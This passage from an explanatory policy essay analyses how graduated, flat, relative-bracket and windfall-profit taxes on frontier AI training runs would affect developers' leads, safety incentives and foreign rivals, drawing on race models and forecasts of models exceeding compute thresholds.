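Developers could also divide their work among smaller models, and they have the hardware to do so. A developer would owe nothing on four specialised one-unit models, but $0.6bn on a general model of four units. With the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, a laboratory could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, which estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A developer could also add one unit of training to an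 existing three-unit model. The addition would be exempt if it counted as a new run, but would incur $0.4bn in tax if it counted as the last part of a four-unit run.

The research that makes smaller runs possible would mostly escape the tax. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of them took negligible compute to develop, and a limit equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design on which most current language models are based, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. The tax-free band in the invented schedule is 2.5 million times larger.

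Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, and a developer may need far more compute to find out whether an idea works at full scale. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and the closed laboratories' private methods. Still, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Two years from now, a model as good as today's four-unit model would take 0.44 units to train, and its developer would owe no tax. A fixed schedule therefore lets followers reach old capabilities untaxed while taxing the developers who use the largest runs to reach new ones.

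### Fixed brackets and moving brackets

Training runs outgrow fixed brackets quickly. If the three developers in the original schedule each made their runs four times larger every year, they would pay these average rates:

| Developer | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 4 units, 15% | 16 units, 34% | 64 units, 38% |
| Middle | 2 units, 5% | 8 units, 27.5% | 32 units, 37% |
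| Smallest | 0.5 units, 0% | 2 units, 5% | 8 units, 27.5% |

After two years, all three would pay 40% on their next unit, and the gap in average rates between the largest two would have fallen from ten percentage points to less than two. The tax would be much heavier but would hardly handicap the frontrunner against its nearest rival.

Forecasts of how many models will pass existing legal thresholds also suggest that fixed brackets would soon cover many more models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expect 103 to 306 models to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165), and 45 to 148 to exceed 10²⁶ (median 81). Both are 90% ranges. In April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2. The tax in the invented schedule starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, so on these forecasts the number of taxed models would rise from about two to several dozen in less than four years.

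Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528, depending mainly on how much investors spend. Both forecasts extrapolate from years in which pre-training dominated. If developers keep getting more from smaller training runs, the counts could be lower, and a tax would reduce them further.

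A legislature could instead define the brackets relative to the largest run. Kumar and Manning find that this keeps the number of covered models stable, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. In the invented schedule, the 10% rate would start at a quarter of the largest run and the 40% rate at three quarters. The three developers would keep paying 15%, 5% and nothing, however large their runs became.

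But the brackets would widen each time the frontrunner enlarged its run, so its tax would always be 15% of the run's cost. One more unit would cost it $1.15bn, compared with $1.4bn under the fixed schedule. The middle developer's next unit would cost $1.1bn, so most of the frontrunner's handicap on the next unit would disappear. A closer challenger, with a run of 3.5 units against the frontrunner's four, would be worse off because it would pay 40% on its next small addition. In a race as close as the one in late 2026, this tax could handicap the second developer more than the first.

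Basing the brackets on last year's largest run would remove that problem, because the frontrunner's actions this year wouldn't affect this year's brackets. However, if the largest run grew fourfold each year, the brackets would always be a year out of date, and the developers would pay the middle column's rates every year. The government could correct for this by multiplying last year's figure by four, but if the largest run then only doubled, the frontrunner's average rate would fall to 5%.

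Every relative schedule rewards a developer for staying a little smaller than the leader. A run of four units costs $4.6bn with tax, while a run of three costs $3.2bn and avoids the top rate. A surcharge on the largest run alone would make this incentive much stronger, since two developers planning similar runs would each want the other's to be bigger. Because the reward is for using less compute, a developer with better methods could benefit from it while leading in capability. That limits its value to people who might otherwise welcome it as a tax on leading itself.

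Governments already have ways to move thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the Act's threshold, and how the revoked American order gave the commerce secretary a similar power. They also discuss thresholds in "effective compute", which would adjust for better training methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate it.

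Adjusting the brackets for more efficient training methods would lower them over time. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP falls to about 10²⁵ after two years, whereas a threshold tied to the largest run rises to 1.6 × 10²⁷. The lower threshold makes sense for a tax on dangerous capability, but the higher one is needed to keep the tax on the frontrunner.

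### Taxing size during the race

The next table compares several designs under the invented schedule, with fixed budgets. It adds a foreign developer that spends $2bn on compute and pays no tax. Leads are in doublings of compute, so a lead of 1 means the frontrunner has twice as much.

| Design | Frontrunner's units | Middle developer's units | Lead at home | Lead over the foreign rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
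| No tax, or a tax on profits after the race | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Graduated tax on run size | 3.57 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Flat tax that raises the same revenue | 3.68 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Graduated tax that buys compute for the middle developer | 3.57 | 2.43 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

A graduated tax on run size fits the first position, that the largest developers should pay more. It raises money during the race, which matters to politicians who want to help workers now. Those who want to protect the lead object that it shortens the lead. A flat tax of 8.7% would raise the same $0.52bn without shortening the leader's advantage over domestic rivals, and Jensen and colleagues' results favoured a flat tax over a graduated one when safety and speed conflict strongly. Those who want to tax leading itself object that a graduated tax on run size lets the winner keep the whole prize.

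### Taxing profits after the race

A graduated tax on profits could start at a level that no developer reaches until one has won the race. The nearest proposal is the Windfall Clause (O'Keefe et al., 2020), under which developers would promise in advance to give away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. The pledge is voluntary, but a government could impose the same schedule as a tax.

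Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' race. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. A new number, w, measures how developers feel about where the money goes. At w = 0 they value it as much as keeping the profits, and at w = 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster. If Δ is the lead and e is enmity, then

leader's safety level = Δ(1 − τw) / ((1 − τ)e)

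up to a maximum of 1. The lead itself doesn't change. The pledge makes the leader safer because the loser also benefits from what the winner gives away, so the second team has less reason to cut corners to overtake.

With enmity at 0.8, as in the earlier example, and w at 0.4, the formula gives these results:

| Lead | Safety level without a pledge | Smallest pledge that gives full safety | Leader's expected payoff without and with the pledge |
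|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | None needed | 1 and 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 36% | 0.75 and 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 83% | 0.25 and 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 98% | 0.025 and 0.61 |

At a lead of 0.4, the leader gives away most of its prize and is still better off, because its AI now works for certain instead of half the time. The closer the race, the more the leader gains from a pledge and the larger the pledge has to be. A leader that is already fully safe gains nothing and so has no reason to sign. Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge bind only if every competitor signs. They find that developers are generally more willing to join when the race is more dangerous.

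A tax wouldn't need anyone's consent, but its effect would still depend on w. At a lead of 0.4, a 50% tax on the winner raises the safety level from 0.5 to 0.8 if w is 0.4, but only to 0.6 if developers dislike the government's spending as much as they dislike a rival's victory. If they see the tax as equivalent to destroying the money, it has no effect on safety, because it also makes a rival's success less valuable to the loser. The earlier formula for a tax on the winner didn't include this, because it left the loser's payoff unchanged.

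Of the designs compared here, a tax on windfall profits comes closest to satisfying the second and third positions together, because it shrinks the reward for winning without reducing the lead. People who hold the first position would get a tax based on ability to pay, but only after the race was over. The main remaining difficulty is collecting the tax, as Bova and colleagues mention that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Their results also depend on a race with one winner, in which developers adjust their safety very readily when enmity falls.

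The level of profit at which the tax starts matters too. Developers spend their ordinary profits on the next training run, so a graduated tax on those profits would take money from the frontrunner during the race. It would handicap profitable developers such as Google more than those that rely on investors' money.

### Giving credit for safety work

A government could keep the graduated tax on run size and let developers deduct verified safety spending from what they owe. With a full credit, a frontrunner that owed $0.6bn could spend that sum on testing instead. Its lead would still shrink, because it would have no more money for capability than under the plain tax, but the $0.6bn would pay for precautions. This answers part of the second position's complaint and keeps the higher charge on size that the first position wants, though it doesn't change the size of the prize.

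An ordinary tax credit is worth most to the developers that owe the most tax. In the example, the middle developer owes $0.1bn and could claim at most that much, and the smallest could claim nothing. If the most desperate developers take the biggest risks, the credit would not reach them. The government could pay the credit in cash to developers that owe no tax, but it would then subsidise laggards, some of which would have done the work anyway.

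The credit is also better at getting developers to spend money on safety than at getting them to delay. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a developer $3bn in lost business, so a credit of at most $0.6bn wouldn't persuade it to wait. The credit might pay for outside testers or better security, provided somebody could check the work. Heim and Koessler suggest using compute only as a first filter, followed by closer evaluation of the models it flags. The same approach would limit how many credit claims inspectors had to examine, though it wouldn't settle which experiments count as safety work.

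### Where the revenue goes

In the table, the tax alone cuts the frontrunner's lead over the middle developer by about a tenth. Using the revenue to buy compute for that developer brings the total cut to 44%, so most of the levelling comes from the spending. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with enmity at 0.8, the tax and subsidy together would reduce a lead of 0.4 to 0.22 and raise the risk of disaster from 50% to 72%, compared with 55% under the tax alone.

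The subsidy also undoes the slowdown. The tax removes about half a unit from the three developers' combined compute of 6.5 units, and the subsidy restores all of it. This use of the money suits only the first of the three positions.

Shared safety research would help every developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a ten-week lead counts as about 0.2 if full precautions take a year. If research cuts that time to eight months, the same lead counts as 0.3, and the leader's safety level rises from 0.25 to about 0.375. A tax that shortens the lead by a tenth therefore does no harm in this model if the research it pays for also cuts the time precautions take by a tenth.

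In Fudenberg and Koh's model, public research could also help by making the safety threshold rise faster. With α and β at 30% and 20% as before, if the threshold rises at 0.6 of full speed instead of 0.5, the dividing lines fall from 5% and 15% a year to 4% and 12%. Two firms facing a risk of 4.5% could then sustain a careful pace, which they couldn't before.

This use of the revenue suits the second position best, since it can make up for a shorter lead. It is unknown whether half a billion dollars would buy enough progress. Some of the results would make AI more capable as well as safer. Researchers outside the companies would also need access to the newest models, and developers might cut their own safety budgets once the government was paying. A tax on windfall profits couldn't fund such research in time, because the money would arrive after the race.

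### Untaxed rivals abroad

The graduated tax in the table cuts the frontrunner's lead over the foreign developer by 16%, but its lead over its rival at home by only 10%. The foreign developer also pays less to expand: $2bn to go from two units to four, while the middle developer at home would pay $2.5bn with tax. Even the flat tax, which doesn't change the order of developers at home, helps foreign developers catch up with all the developers it covers.

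The size of this effect depends on the disadvantages foreign developers already face. American export controls make advanced chips harder for Chinese companies to obtain, so a small American tax might offset only part of their disadvantage. But some chips get past the controls. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3bn of chips into China through Malaysia. Barnett also thinks export controls are unlikely to slow the development of better training methods in rival states, because those states probably have enough hardware for it.

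A government could tax every model sold in its territory, wherever the developer trained it. The tax would apply to foreign companies that sell there, and domestic companies couldn't avoid it by training abroad. It wouldn't apply to foreign developers that sell only in their own countries, or to military projects that sell nothing.

Relative brackets could give some protection if they were set relative to the largest run in the world. If a foreign developer trained an eight-unit model, the domestic frontrunner, with its four units, would pay 5% instead of 15%. But the tax authority would have to know the size of a run that a foreign government might be hiding, and domestic developers would gain by exaggerating it.

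A tax on windfall profits has the same gap, since a foreign winner wouldn't owe it. Bova and colleagues leave the question of how to apply the Windfall Clause across borders to later research. Their condition that the pledge binds only when every competitor has signed at least protects a country from handicapping itself. A government could similarly write its tax to take effect only once the other leading countries had passed their own, but any one of them could then block it by refusing to pass one.
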